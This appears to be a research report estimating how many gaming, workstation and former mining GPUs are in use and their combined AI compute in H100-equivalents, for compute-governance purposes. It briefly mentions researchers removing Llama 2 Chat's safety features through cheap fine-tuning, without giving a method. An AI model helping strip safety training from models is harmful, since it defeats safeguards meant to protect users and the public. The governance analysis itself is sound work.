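# Consumer and gaming GPUs in estimates of global AI compute

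## What is being counted, and why gaming GPUs are disputed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, mainly for games. GPUs have since become the standard hardware for artificial intelligence, and the world's top five supercomputers in June 2025 all ran on them, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

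Estimates of the world's AI compute (the total computing power available for AI work) usually count only the GPUs and similar chips that companies install in data centers, leaving out the graphics cards in gaming PCs and professional workstations. Excluding these cards matters when estimating how much of the world's AI compute a law or treaty would reach, because almost no AI rules cover them.

### Why one chip serves games and neural networks

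To draw a three-dimensional scene, a computer stores each corner of each object as a list of four numbers and multiplies that list by a matrix, a grid of numbers that encodes the camera's position. Each corner takes only 16 multiplications and 12 additions, but a scene can have millions of corners, and a game redraws it dozens of times a second. No corner's result depends on any other's, so a GPU's thousands of small arithmetic units can process many corners at once. A computer's central processor (CPU) has far fewer but more versatile cores, which suit steps that must be done in order.

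Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned values, called weights. The chip can compute each number in the output, which is a sum of products, without waiting for the others. The matrices are much larger than those in a game, often thousands of rows by thousands of columns, but the operation is identical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010–2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training.

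Chip makers often sell one design to several kinds of customer. Nvidia used its 2018 Turing design in GeForce RTX 20 gaming cards, Quadro RTX workstation cards for professionals, and the Tesla T4 for servers. A workstation card often carries the same chip as a gaming card but has more memory. Top data-center products differ more from gaming cards. They have faster memory and faster links to neighboring chips, and they are built to fit server racks.

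Data-center GPUs also cost far more than gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote before GPT-5 existed, puts the price of a high-end gaming card at less than a tenth of a data-center GPU's. Per dollar, the gaming card offers about three to six times as much theoretical speed. Part of the price gap comes from Nvidia's commercial policy. Its driver license forbids the use of its consumer cards in data centers, and IAPS adds that the company has artificially limited the AI performance of some of them.

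AI work on these chips includes training, fine-tuning and inference, which require very different amounts of compute. Training sets a model's weights by running huge amounts of data through it, and is the most compute-intensive part of development. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model with a much smaller amount of further training. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. By contrast, researchers cited by Sastry and colleagues removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat by fine-tuning it with one GPU and $200.

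### Speed on paper and speed in use

The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations it performs per second, though people often use the term loosely for integer arithmetic too. A FLOP/s figure means little without its number format. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. Neural networks tolerate low precision surprisingly well, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 or fewer, which saves memory and raises speed.

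The research organization Epoch AI notes that peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so roughly 1,980 trillion in 8-bit. Both are "dense" figures, which count every operation. Makers also advertise higher "sparse" figures, which assume that the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. Sources give conflicting peaks for the same gaming card partly because they confuse formats, or confuse dense and sparse figures.

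Epoch AI gets round the large numbers with a reference chip. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by those of one H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents (H100e) = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

The seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip designed by Google, counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The same formula can be applied to gaming cards. If a card had a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, 100 of them would make about 33 H100e.

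An H100-equivalent is still calculated from specification sheets, and Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy for performance. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. For training, the standard correction is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 training operations would take about 5.6 million GPU-hours at the H100's full 16-bit peak, and about 18.7 million at the 30 percent utilization that Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate.

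Data centers do not reach their peak figures either. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) cites average GPU use of 30–50 percent in such facilities, though the figure is second-hand and "GPU use" may be a looser measure than MFU. An estimate that discounts gaming cards to their achieved speed must also discount H100s, or the gaming cards will look worse than they are.

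### Stock and sales

A chip count can cover the chips sold in a year or the stock in use on a given date. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates the stock from sales. For each past year, it multiplies spending on GPUs by the computing speed bought per dollar and by the share of that year's GPUs still working, then adds up the results. The total was about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21.

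Much of that range comes from a guess about how long GPUs last. The central estimate assumes a mean life of six years, the low estimate assumes three, and the high estimate assumes that every GPU since 2010 still works. The guess hardly matters for data-center chips, because their stock has grown so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025. If a stock triples every year, eight-ninths of it is less than two years old, so the total changes little whether or not older chips still work. If sales are flat, assuming a life of six years instead of three doubles the estimated stock. Estimates of gaming cards depend much more on the assumed lifespan than estimates of AI accelerators do.

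Sales totals also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e. By May, Epoch AI put sales through the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. About 16 million of those would have been running at year-end if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

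H100-equivalents are easily confused with physical chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI for 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" worldwide, but this is very probably Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different because a new chip can count as two or more H100s and an old one as less than one.

### Governed compute and its denominator

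Governing compute means controlling chips in order to control what people do with AI. Sastry and colleagues divide this into visibility (knowing who has how much compute and what they do with it), allocation (influencing who gets it) and enforcement (stopping forbidden uses). A government might require a license to export a chip, keep a register of owners, or have the chip report its location. In an estimate, compute counts as governed if a stated rule of this kind covers the chips that provide it, so the same chip can count under one rule but not under another.

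Koopmanschap and Barten start from the stricter principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime, which in their version means keeping chips in monitored facilities. They analyze only AI accelerators and leave to further research whether consumer GPUs could also produce violations. That is a major open question under their own principle, because the regime would have to cover any collection of gaming cards big enough to break the agreement.

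A statement such as "this rule covers 80 percent of AI compute" depends as much on the total as on the rule. Epoch AI attributes about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) to OpenAI at the end of 2025. That same amount is 8.5 percent of the 20 million H100e sold, 11 percent of the 16 million running if chips start running one quarter after sale, or 14 percent of the 12 million running if they take two quarters.

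Gaming cards enter the calculation in the same place. If no rule covers them, then:

governed share = G ÷ (D + u × C)

G is the governed compute, D is all compute on dedicated AI accelerators, and C is the raw compute of consumer cards, calculated as the number of cards times their peak speed. The factor u is the fraction of C that is usable for a stated kind of AI work. Most published counts in effect set u to zero. Setting it to one counts each FLOP on a home gaming card the same as a FLOP on a data center chip.

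### Why people disagree

The case for taking gaming GPUs seriously starts with their performance. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia's leading gaming GPUs are "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its leading data-center GPUs. Gaming GPUs are also easier to buy, because high-end consumer cards are largely exempt from US export controls. IAPS judged that Chinese buyers could probably acquire millions of them this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls depend on someone being able to stop restricted buyers from combining many weaker chips into the equivalent of strong ones, but that the controls themselves provide no way to do this.

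Aarne and Petrie nonetheless conclude that consumer GPUs could probably be exempt, because the cards are spread among millions of owners and a single buyer trying to collect a large share of them would be conspicuous. They also think it unlikely that anyone will ever train very powerful models across home computers, though they accept that small numbers of cards would remain available for fine-tuning and inference. Sastry and colleagues also want to exclude consumer-scale compute from governance, chiefly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. But they add that nothing fundamental rules out training on many linked gaming GPUs, and that the loss of performance might not deter a determined actor. Even IAPS expected its hypothetical stockpile to fall short of the frontier.

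Few people deny that gaming GPUs add up to a lot of raw arithmetic, and nobody thinks all of it is available for training a frontier model. The dispute is over u, the usable fraction. It has to be estimated for a specific workload, and an estimate for inference is almost no use for training. A small model that fits on one card can answer questions without help from other cards, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which home internet connections do badly. Some limits reduce the total proportionally, so a card that is free for a quarter of the day supplies a quarter of its arithmetic. Memory is more of an all-or-nothing limit, because a model too big for the card runs very slowly or not at all.

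### Which chips count as consumer GPUs

This count covers discrete GPUs, which have their own memory, in desktops, laptops and workstations. It includes cards that once mined cryptocurrency if they still work. Many gaming laptops also have a weaker GPU built into the processor, which is not counted. Counting everything that can do arithmetic would be too broad to be useful, because very few chips are made for AI. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and under 1 percent even of the advanced ones.

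Game consoles are excluded, though their graphics chips are similar to those in gaming PCs. Console makers restrict what software can run on them, and Aarne and Petrie cite consoles as devices on which it is difficult to run arbitrary software. The exclusion would be harder to defend if a way around those restrictions became widespread.

Phones are excluded because each one is weak and runs on a battery, but their combined compute is not negligible. *How are compute assets distributed in the world*, an informal forum discussion, includes a rough estimate for low-power ARM chips, the kind used in phones and many other small devices. It multiplies 27 billion chips sold in 2020 by 10 billion operations per second each and then by five, presumably for years in service. The result, 1.35 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is about a third of what AI Impacts later estimated for GPUs, so a raw count that included these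 chips would contain a substantial amount of compute from phones and household gadgets.

Integrated graphics, built into the same chip as a computer's main processor, are the hardest to classify. Most have few arithmetic units and share the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower than a graphics card's. But that memory can be large, and some recent machines, including some of Apple's, can hold language models too big for most gaming cards. Integrated graphics are excluded here because they add little computing power for their number and because market analysts count add-in boards separately. Older totals may include them. The AI Impacts figure appears to, since at least one of the market reports behind it does.

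## How many gaming, workstation and former mining GPUs are in use

About 310 million consumer GPUs were probably in use at the end of September 2026, roughly 230 million of them on boards in desktops and workstations and 80 million in laptops. The true number could be as low as 210 million or as high as 375 million. Nobody counts working cards directly, so the figure has to come from sales and an assumed lifespan, as in AI Impacts' estimate:

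installed base = sum over past years of (cards shipped that year × fraction of them still in use)

If makers shipped 40 million cards in each of two years, and people still use 90 percent of the newer ones and half of the older ones, the installed base is 36 million plus 20 million, or 56 million. Former mining cards don't need to be added separately, because almost all of them were ordinary gaming cards that the sales figures already include.

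### Shipments since 2019

Most published figures for graphics card sales come from one market research firm, Jon Peddie Research. Each quarter it estimates how many add-in boards the industry has shipped. It sells the full report for $3,000 and publishes a short summary, which the trade press uses for its numbers.

About 41.5 million graphics boards shipped in 2020, about 3 million more than in 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *2020 GPU Sales Failed to Impress, Despite Record Demand*. Shipments rose to 49.2 million in 2021, then fell to 37.9 million in 2022, an all-time low according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Maintains Dominance as Sales of Graphics Cards Hit All-Time Low*. They fell again to about 31 million in 2023 and partly recovered to 34.7 million in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs GPU market share from Nvidia as GPU shipments rise slightly*.

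Graphics board shipments rose by nearly 10 million in 2025, the year Nvidia released its RTX 50 series. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* puts the 2025 total at 44.28 million, while Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) puts it at 44.8 million. For 2026, Peddie reports 11.8 million boards in the first quarter (*Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*), 12.5 million in the second (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*) and 11.2 million in the third (the Q3’26 report). That makes 35.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, and about 313 million since the start of 2019.

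All of these figures are estimates, and some have been shaky. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) reports that the firm first put AMD's share at 5 percent for the last quarter of 2025, then added 400,000 AMD cards and raised it to 8 percent. The firm also once counted a batch of Intel's data-center chips as gaming GPUs, which made Intel look as big as AMD. Some of the arithmetic in its summaries is also hard to follow. For the third quarter of 2025, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) gives 12.0 million boards and 19.2 million desktop processors, or 63 boards per 100 processors, but reports the ratio as 162 percent.

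These errors affect estimates of AMD's market share much more than estimates of the stock, because an extra 400,000 cards is about 0.2 percent of the boards in use. A delay in the data affects the stock estimate more. PC Gamer cites the website 3DCenter as saying that the figures record deliveries to card makers, who may stockpile the GPUs, rather than sales to the public. If a GPU takes one quarter to get from a card maker into a PC, about 11 million of the boards shipped by September 2026 were not yet in use.

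### Servers and workstations in the totals

An estimate of all AI compute adds consumer cards to dedicated AI accelerators, so any server boards in the consumer total would be counted twice. The current series appears to exclude them. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports data-center GPU shipments of 3.75 million for the third quarter of 2026 and notes that the PC total excludes them. The summary of the board report also tracks data-center boards separately.

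The older totals, for 2019 to 2021, may include some server cards. In 2021 the firm described add-in boards as going into desktop PCs, workstations, servers, rendering farms, mining farms and scientific instruments, according to TheLostSwede, a news editor at the hardware site TechPowerUp. Even if server cards made up 5 percent of boards in those years, excluding them would remove only about 3 million of the boards still in use today, because many cards of that age are no longer in use.

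According to the same description, the series already includes workstation cards, and the summary for that quarter attributes some of the growth to record workstation volumes. Adding a separate estimate for these cards would count them twice. The public summaries do not give their share of the total, which would be useful to know because of their larger memories.

### How long cards stay in use

In *Shipments of graphics add-in boards increase for third quarter in a row*, Dow (2024) counts more than 2.3 billion boards sold since 2000. That number is hard to reconcile with the yearly series, because it would require average sales of about 111 million a year from 2000 to 2018, close to the record of 116 million that Tom's Hardware gives for 1998. Most of those boards were scrapped long ago.

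No good public records show when people stop using graphics cards, so the simplest approach is to assume a survival curve and test how much the answer depends on it. If every card stays in use for two years and the share still in use then falls linearly to zero at ten years, the mean life is six years, which AI Impacts also assumes in its central estimate. Boards sold in 2021 were on average 5.25 years old at the end of September 2026, so the share still in use would be (10 − 5.25) ÷ 8, or 59 percent.

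| Year shipped | Boards shipped (millions) | Share still in use | Boards in use, September 2026 (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 38.5 | 34% | 13 |
| 2020 | 41.5 | 47% | 19 |
| 2021 | 49.2 | 59% | 29 |
| 2022 | 37.9 | 72% | 27 |
| 2023 | 31 | 84% | 26 |
| 2024 | 34.7 | 97% | 34 |
| 2025 | 44.8 | 100% | 45 |
| 2026, to September | 35.5 | 100% | 36 |
| Total | 313 | | 229 |

The total leaves out cards sold before 2019. Tom's Hardware remarked that sales were higher before then. If that means roughly 45 million boards a year in 2017 and 2018, which is a guess, the same curve adds about 14 million. This roughly offsets the 11 million recent boards that may not yet have reached a buyer, so 230 million is a reasonable central figure.

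The total depends heavily on how long cards stay in use. If they start going out of use after one year and none lasts beyond seven, the mean life is four years and the total falls to about 160 million. If they start going out of use after three years and the last go at thirteen, the mean is eight years and the total rises to about 265 million. With an eight-year mean, about 60 million boards from 2014 to 2018 would still be in use, but those are the slowest cards and matter little for AI.

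Some evidence supports the longer lives. People put off replacing cards when prices rise, and Peddie says in *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* that customers who would normally be replacing their PCs and cards "are holding off." A replaced card may also go into a second PC or be sold used, so it stays in the installed base without appearing in the sales figures again. But many old cards that still work are left in drawers and can't be used until someone reinstalls them.

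### The firm's own forecasts of the installed base

Jon Peddie Research estimates the installed base but publishes only a forecast for several years ahead. That forecast has changed too much to be of much help in choosing a survival curve. When the firm published its figures for the third quarter of 2024, TechPowerUp reported the forecast as 119 million for 2028. Less than two years later, it was 193 million for 2030.

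| Quarter of the report | Forecast installed base (millions) | End of forecast period | Forecast yearly change in shipments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | 119 | 2028 | −6.0% |
| Q4 2024 | 119 | 2028 | −4.3% |
| Q1 2025 | 130 | 2028 | −10.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 163 | 2028 | −5.4% |
| Q3 2025 | 152 | 2029 | −0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 172 | 2028 or 2029 | −5.9% |
| Q1 2026 | 183 | 2029 | −3.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 193 | 2030 | −2.5% |

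Higher sales clearly explain part of the rise. A 6 percent fall from 2024 would have put 2025 sales at under 33 million boards, but the industry shipped almost 45 million. Between January 2024 and September 2026 it shipped 115 million, nearly as many as the entire installed base the firm had expected for 2028.

Other changes to the forecast make less sense. *PC AIB shipments follow seasonality, show nominal increase for Q4’24* (Peddie, 2025) forecast 119 million. One quarter later, Jon Peddie Research's *PC AIB Shipments Follow Seasonality, Show Nominal Increase for Q4’24* (2025) forecast 130 million, even though the firm now expected shipments to shrink more than twice as fast. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (Jon Peddie Research, 2025) raised the forecast to 163 million. After another quarter it dropped to 152 million, although the outlook for sales had improved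 and the end date was a year later. The firm must have changed some other assumption, possibly the lifespan, but its summaries do not explain the changes.

It is unclear whether the forecasts measure boards in use or simply add up several years of sales. If sales fall from 34.7 million boards in 2024 by 6 percent a year, as in the first forecast, they total 119 million from 2025 to 2028, exactly the installed base in that forecast. This could be a coincidence, and the same calculation does not reproduce the figures in the later forecasts. If the firm does model boards in use, its figure of 193 million equals a little under five years of forecast sales, which suggests a mean life between the four-year and six-year cases above.

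### Laptop GPUs

The board series doesn't count the discrete GPUs in gaming laptops, and much less is known about them. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in early 2021 that the company had "50 million GeForce laptop gamers." Tom's Hardware took this as the number of laptop GPUs sold so far, though the wording better fits a count of users. Kress said gaming laptops had grown sevenfold in seven years and were probably the fastest-growing gaming platform. If that growth then stopped and new laptops only replaced old ones, the number would still be around 50 million, not counting laptops with AMD GPUs.

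A second estimate starts from Jon Peddie Research's forecasts for PC graphics of all kinds, including integrated graphics. The firm's *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* forecasts an installed base of 3 billion GPUs in 2029, with discrete GPUs in 12 percent of PCs. The firm counted about 1.22 GPUs for every PC processor that quarter. At that ratio, 3 billion GPUs would mean about 2.46 billion PCs, 295 million of them with a discrete GPU. Subtracting the 183 million desktop boards the firm forecast for 2029 leaves about 110 million laptops with discrete GPUs.

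This estimate is weak. Two quarters earlier, Peddie reported in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* that 25 percent of PCs had discrete GPUs, on almost the same base, and the same calculation gives about 470 million laptops. Also, 3 billion GPUs is more than ten years of sales at the current rate, while the firm's forecasts for boards imply less than five years' worth. The 3 billion very likely includes many machines no longer in use, so 110 million looks high for laptops. The 80 million used here is the midpoint between 50 and 110 million.

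Recent sales figures do not narrow the range. TechSpot's *GPU shipments surged 12% despite weaker PC demand and higher memory costs* (2026) reports that combined shipments of discrete GPUs for desktops and laptops rose 12.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, slightly more than the 10 percent that Peddie gives for desktop boards alone. In the third quarter the combined total fell 8.4 percent. Desktop boards fell 4 percent according to one of the firm's November reports and 9.9 percent according to another published a week later, so it is unclear whether laptops did better or worse than desktops.

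### Which cards people own

Estimating computing speed requires knowing the mix of models as well as the number of cards. The best public source on the mix of models is the monthly hardware survey on Steam, the largest online store for PC games. The survey asks a sample of users for permission to record their computers' hardware.

No single model has a large share. Kundu's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market with 92% share* reports that the most common card in November 2025 was Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060, with 4.33 percent. The most common card in the new 50 series, the RTX 5070, had 2.23 percent. Nvidia made all of the top ten discrete cards. If the survey percentages applied to all 310 million GPUs, about 13 million RTX 3060s and 7 million RTX 5070s would be in use.

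The RTX 3060, the most common gaming card, went on sale in early 2021, so its design was almost five years old. That fits a mean card life of six years better than one of four, though many of the cards are newer than the design because Nvidia kept selling them for years.

Memory sizes are just as mixed. The RTX 3060 and RTX 5070 usually have 12 gigabytes, the RTX 4060 has 8, the RTX 4090 has 24 and the RTX 5090 has 32. Cards with 24 gigabytes or more are probably a small minority because of their price. The RTX 4090 cost $1,599 at launch in 2022, when the average board sold for $637, based on Tom's Hardware's figures. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, notes that memory has grown with each generation and that even entry-level boards now have as much as only more expensive ones once did. But nearly 40 percent of the boards in use in the table above date from 2022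 or earlier.

The Steam survey's sample is biased because it covers only computers with Steam installed whose users agree to take part. These rarely include engineering workstations, render farms or mining rigs, so the survey probably undercounts professional cards with a lot of memory. It also misses gaming cards in offices and research labs. Frequent players are more likely to receive the invitation than people who have not opened Steam for months, and they probably own newer cards. The survey's percentages include PCs with only integrated graphics, so they somewhat understate each discrete card's share of all discrete cards. Overall, the survey is a fair guide to what active gamers own but a poor guide to the top of the range, where a few million cards could matter most for AI.

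### The memory shortage of 2026

Graphics cards and AI accelerators both need memory chips, and in 2026 AI data centers took a growing share of the memory supply. Card makers had to pay more for memory and passed the cost on to buyers. Peddie blamed higher prices and limited supply of memory for the slight fall in the first quarter.

Shipments rose to 12.5 million in the second quarter, which is normally weak. Lilly (2026), in *Desktop GPU Shipments Surge To 4-Year High*, found that this was the highest figure in the firm's reports since the first quarter of 2022, when shipments reached about 13.4 million. Peddie thinks buyers rushed to get a card before prices rose further. Desktop processor sales fell at the same time, so many of these buyers were probably upgrading a PC they already had.

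Shipments usually rise by 13.6 percent in the third quarter as PC makers prepare for the holidays, but this time they fell by 9.9 percent, to 11.2 million. If they had followed the usual pattern, the industry would have shipped about 14 million boards, nearly 3 million more.

This loss of three million boards equals a little over 1 percent of those in use, and some of the missing buyers had bought earlier. The industry shipped 35.5 million boards in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 33 million in the same months of 2025. Peddie had predicted a fall of almost 10 percent for 2026, which would require shipments to drop to about 5 million in the last quarter.

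The shortage could matter more over the next few years. Peddie now expects shipments to fall to 33.6 million in 2028, a quarter below 2025. He also warns that, to save money, manufacturers may stop increasing the memory on each card or change which versions they sell. If so, the stock would age and the typical card would gain memory more slowly. Meanwhile, shipments of data-center GPUs rose 29 percent in the third quarter. The industry now ships one of them for every three graphics boards, and each data-center GPU is far more powerful than the typical gaming card.

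### How many cards mined Ethereum

Until September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people and companies used graphics cards to earn cryptocurrency, mainly on the Ethereum network. A mining computer repeatedly guesses the answer to a numerical puzzle, and each guess requires calculating a scrambled number called a hash. The network pays whoever finds a valid answer first, so a miner's income depends on how many hashes the machine can calculate per second. Ethereum's puzzle required constant reading from a data set of several gigabytes, which graphics cards do well because they have their own fast memory.

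On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system in which holders of the currency validate transactions by putting their own coins at stake. Mining on the network ended that day. The number of cards doing it until then follows from a simple division:

number of cards = hash rate of the network ÷ hash rate of one card

The network ran at roughly 900 trillion hashes per second in its last weeks of mining. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's article on 2020 sales said that a tuned AMD RX 5700 ran at about 52 million hashes per second, and that Nvidia's RTX 3060 Ti and 3070 were similar. These were typical mid-range mining cards. If the average card ran at that speed, the network had about 17 million cards.

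The low estimate is about 7 million cards. It assumes that the average card did 100 million hashes per second, like an RTX 3080, and that specialized mining machines without GPUs supplied a fifth of the network's total. The high estimate is 30 million cards. It assumes that there were no such machines and that the average card did only 30 million hashes per second, like many cheaper or older models. The low estimate is hard to believe because few miners could buy only top-end cards during a shortage. The high estimate is possible, but most miners would have had to run old or cheap cards, leaving many with little profit after electricity costs.

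Most of the mining boom came after 2020. The hash rate of the network roughly tripled during 2021, from about 300 trillion to about 900 trillion hashes per second. At 52 million hashes per second per card, that growth would have taken about 11.5 million additional cards, nearly a quarter of all the boards shipped that year. Some of them will have been older cards that their owners switched to mining, so miners took a smaller share of the new boards. Tom's Hardware argued in early 2021 that miners had added to the shortage of cards but had not made the market much larger, which was a fair reading of 2020.

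### Where the mining cards went

Most of the cards could still do everything a gaming card does, so the obvious option was to sell them to gamers. Some miners moved to smaller cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum Classic, whose hash rate rose several-fold at the time of the switch, but those networks paid out far too little to support all the cards that had mined Ethereum. A few mining firms began renting out GPUs for AI work. Other cards were stored or scrapped. It is uncertain how many cards were sold, kept mining, rented out, stored or scrapped.

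The sales figures are consistent with a large wave of used cards but do not prove there was one. About 6.3 million boards shipped in the first quarter of 2023, far fewer than a year before, according to AleksandarK in *JPR*. Cheap used cards would have drawn buyers away from new ones, but pandemic demand was also ending and shops still had a lot of unsold stock. Shipments had already dropped to 6.8 million in the third quarter of 2022, and most of that quarter came before Ethereum mining ended.

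Some people still mine with GPUs. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's report of the 2025 sales described a mining operation with 52 GPUs, only four of which were made specifically for mining.

Nvidia introduced mining-only cards, called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP), in early 2021 to leave more GeForce cards for gamers. They had no video outputs for a monitor, which ruined their resale value, and only 6 to 10 gigabytes of memory. The most powerful model, the CMP 170HX, used the same chip design as Nvidia's A100 data-center GPU but had 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 40 or 80. Nvidia also restricted some of its arithmetic and the speed of its link to the rest of the computer. The company took in about $550 million from mining-only cards in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022. At an assumed average price of $600, that is fewer than a million cards, a negligible share of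 an installed base in the hundreds of millions.

It is harder to establish whether mining wore out the ordinary cards. Mining cards run day and night, which is hard on their fans and on the material that carries heat away from their memory. But miners often run cards at reduced power to save electricity, which keeps the chip cooler. The reader with the RX 5700 ran it at about 100 watts, while AMD rates the card at 180. Hardware reviewers who tested used mining cards have usually found little or no loss of speed. Their tests cover only a few cards and exclude any that died in mining farms, so they provide almost no evidence of how many failed.

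Mining's effect on how long cards last hardly changes the total. If the 17 million mining cards all date from 2020 and 2021, the six-year survival curve implies that about 9 million are still in use. If mining halved their chance of lasting this long, the installed base would be about 4.5 million cards, or 2 percent, smaller.

Counting former mining cards twice would be a larger error. The firm's 2021 description includes mining farms among the destinations for add-in boards, so a card that mined Ethereum was counted in the shipment figures when it was new. Reselling it to a gamer did not add to the total number of cards. Adding 17 million former mining cards to the 230 million boards would therefore overstate the stock of desktop cards by about 7 percent. Adding 30 million, the high case, would overstate it by 13 percent.

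## Converting cards into FLOP/s

The roughly 310 million consumer GPUs in use at the end of September 2026 have a combined peak speed of about 4.2 × 10^22 dense 8-bit operations per second. That equals about 21 million H100s, with a plausible range of 11 to 32 million. Gaming and workstation cards therefore have about the same combined peak speed as all dedicated AI accelerators sold through the end of 2025, which came to roughly 20 million H100 equivalents.

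The calculation is a multiplication:

total speed = number of cards × average peak speed per card

The average depends on which models people own and which of a card's several peak speeds the estimator uses. For the newest cards, the choice of peak speed can change the answer by a factor of 16.

### Why one card has many peak speeds

Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS" for the company's fastest gaming card, meaning trillions of operations per second. In its architecture paper for the RTX 50 series, Nvidia also lists the card's speed for other kinds of arithmetic:

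| Kind of arithmetic on the RTX 5090 | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Fraction of the advertised figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit, sparse | 3,352 | 1 |
| 4-bit, dense | 1,676 | 1/2 |
| 8-bit, dense | 838 | 1/4 |
| 16-bit, dense, 16-bit accumulation | 419 | 1/8 |
| 16-bit, dense, 32-bit accumulation | 209.5 | 1/16 |
| 32-bit on the ordinary cores | 104.8 | 1/32 |

To reach the sparse FLOP/s figure, developers have to prune a model until at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero, which most don't do.

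The figure halves from 419 to 209.5 when the chip keeps a 32-bit running total instead of a 16-bit one. It accumulates this total as it sums thousands of products for each number in a layer's output. A 16-bit total loses small additions once it grows. For example, adding 1 to 2,048 leaves it unchanged because the format can't represent 2,049. Developers therefore usually train with 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit total. Inference tolerates a 16-bit total better.

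GeForce cards run 32-bit accumulation at half the speed of 16-bit accumulation. Nvidia's workstation cards don't have this penalty, even when they use the same chip. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same GB202 design as the RTX 5090, and Nvidia lists it at 503.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second with either kind of accumulation in its paper on the workstation series. It is 20 percent faster than the RTX 5090 with 16-bit accumulation, which its extra cores and higher clock speed fully explain, but 2.4 times as fast with 32-bit accumulation. Since the chip can run 32-bit accumulation at full speed, Nvidia must be limiting it on gaming cards. The two previous generations show the same pattern.

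The halving also affects 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. With 32-bit accumulation, the RTX 5090 drops from 838 to 419 trillion operations per second. It keeps the full 838 for 8-bit integer arithmetic.

### Checking the published figures

Nvidia's matrix speeds follow a simple rule. Modern Nvidia cards contain tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in a single step. In the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series alike, each tensor core does 512 dense 8-bit operations per clock cycle:

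peak dense 8-bit speed = tensor cores × clock speed × 512

The RTX 5090 has 680 tensor cores and a boost clock of 2.407 billion cycles per second. At 512 operations per core per cycle, that gives 838 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The same calculation matches the dense 8-bit figure for every GeForce and workstation card in the two papers.

Nvidia's figure for the RTX 3080's 32-bit speed on its ordinary cores, 34.1 trillion operations per second, looks wrong. The card has 8,704 of these cores, each doing two operations per cycle at 1.71 billion cycles per second, which makes only 29.8 trillion. Nvidia's matrix speeds for the card are correct, so the error doesn't affect a count in 8-bit operations.

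The rule also shows that tensor cores have not become faster per cycle at 8 bits since 2020. The RTX 5090 is almost three times as fast as the RTX 3090 because it has twice as many tensor cores and a higher clock speed. It also draws up to 575 watts, compared with 350 for the RTX 3090.

Advertised figures make progress look faster than it is because Nvidia has changed the number format it quotes. It advertised the RTX 4090 at 1,321 TOPS, a sparse 8-bit figure, and the RTX 5090 at 3,352 TOPS, a sparse 4-bit figure. That looks like a gain of 150 percent, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* points out that the newer card is only 27 percent faster at 8 bits.

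Specification websites can give a different speed from Nvidia's for the same card. For the RTX 4060 Ti, Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 4060 Family* page gives 353 AI TOPS, while HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4060 Ti Specs* leads with 707. Nvidia's number is for sparse 8-bit arithmetic, and HMC-Tech's is for sparse 4-bit integers. Converting the card to H100-equivalents requires its dense 8-bit speed, which is 177 TOPS.

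### Speeds of common cards

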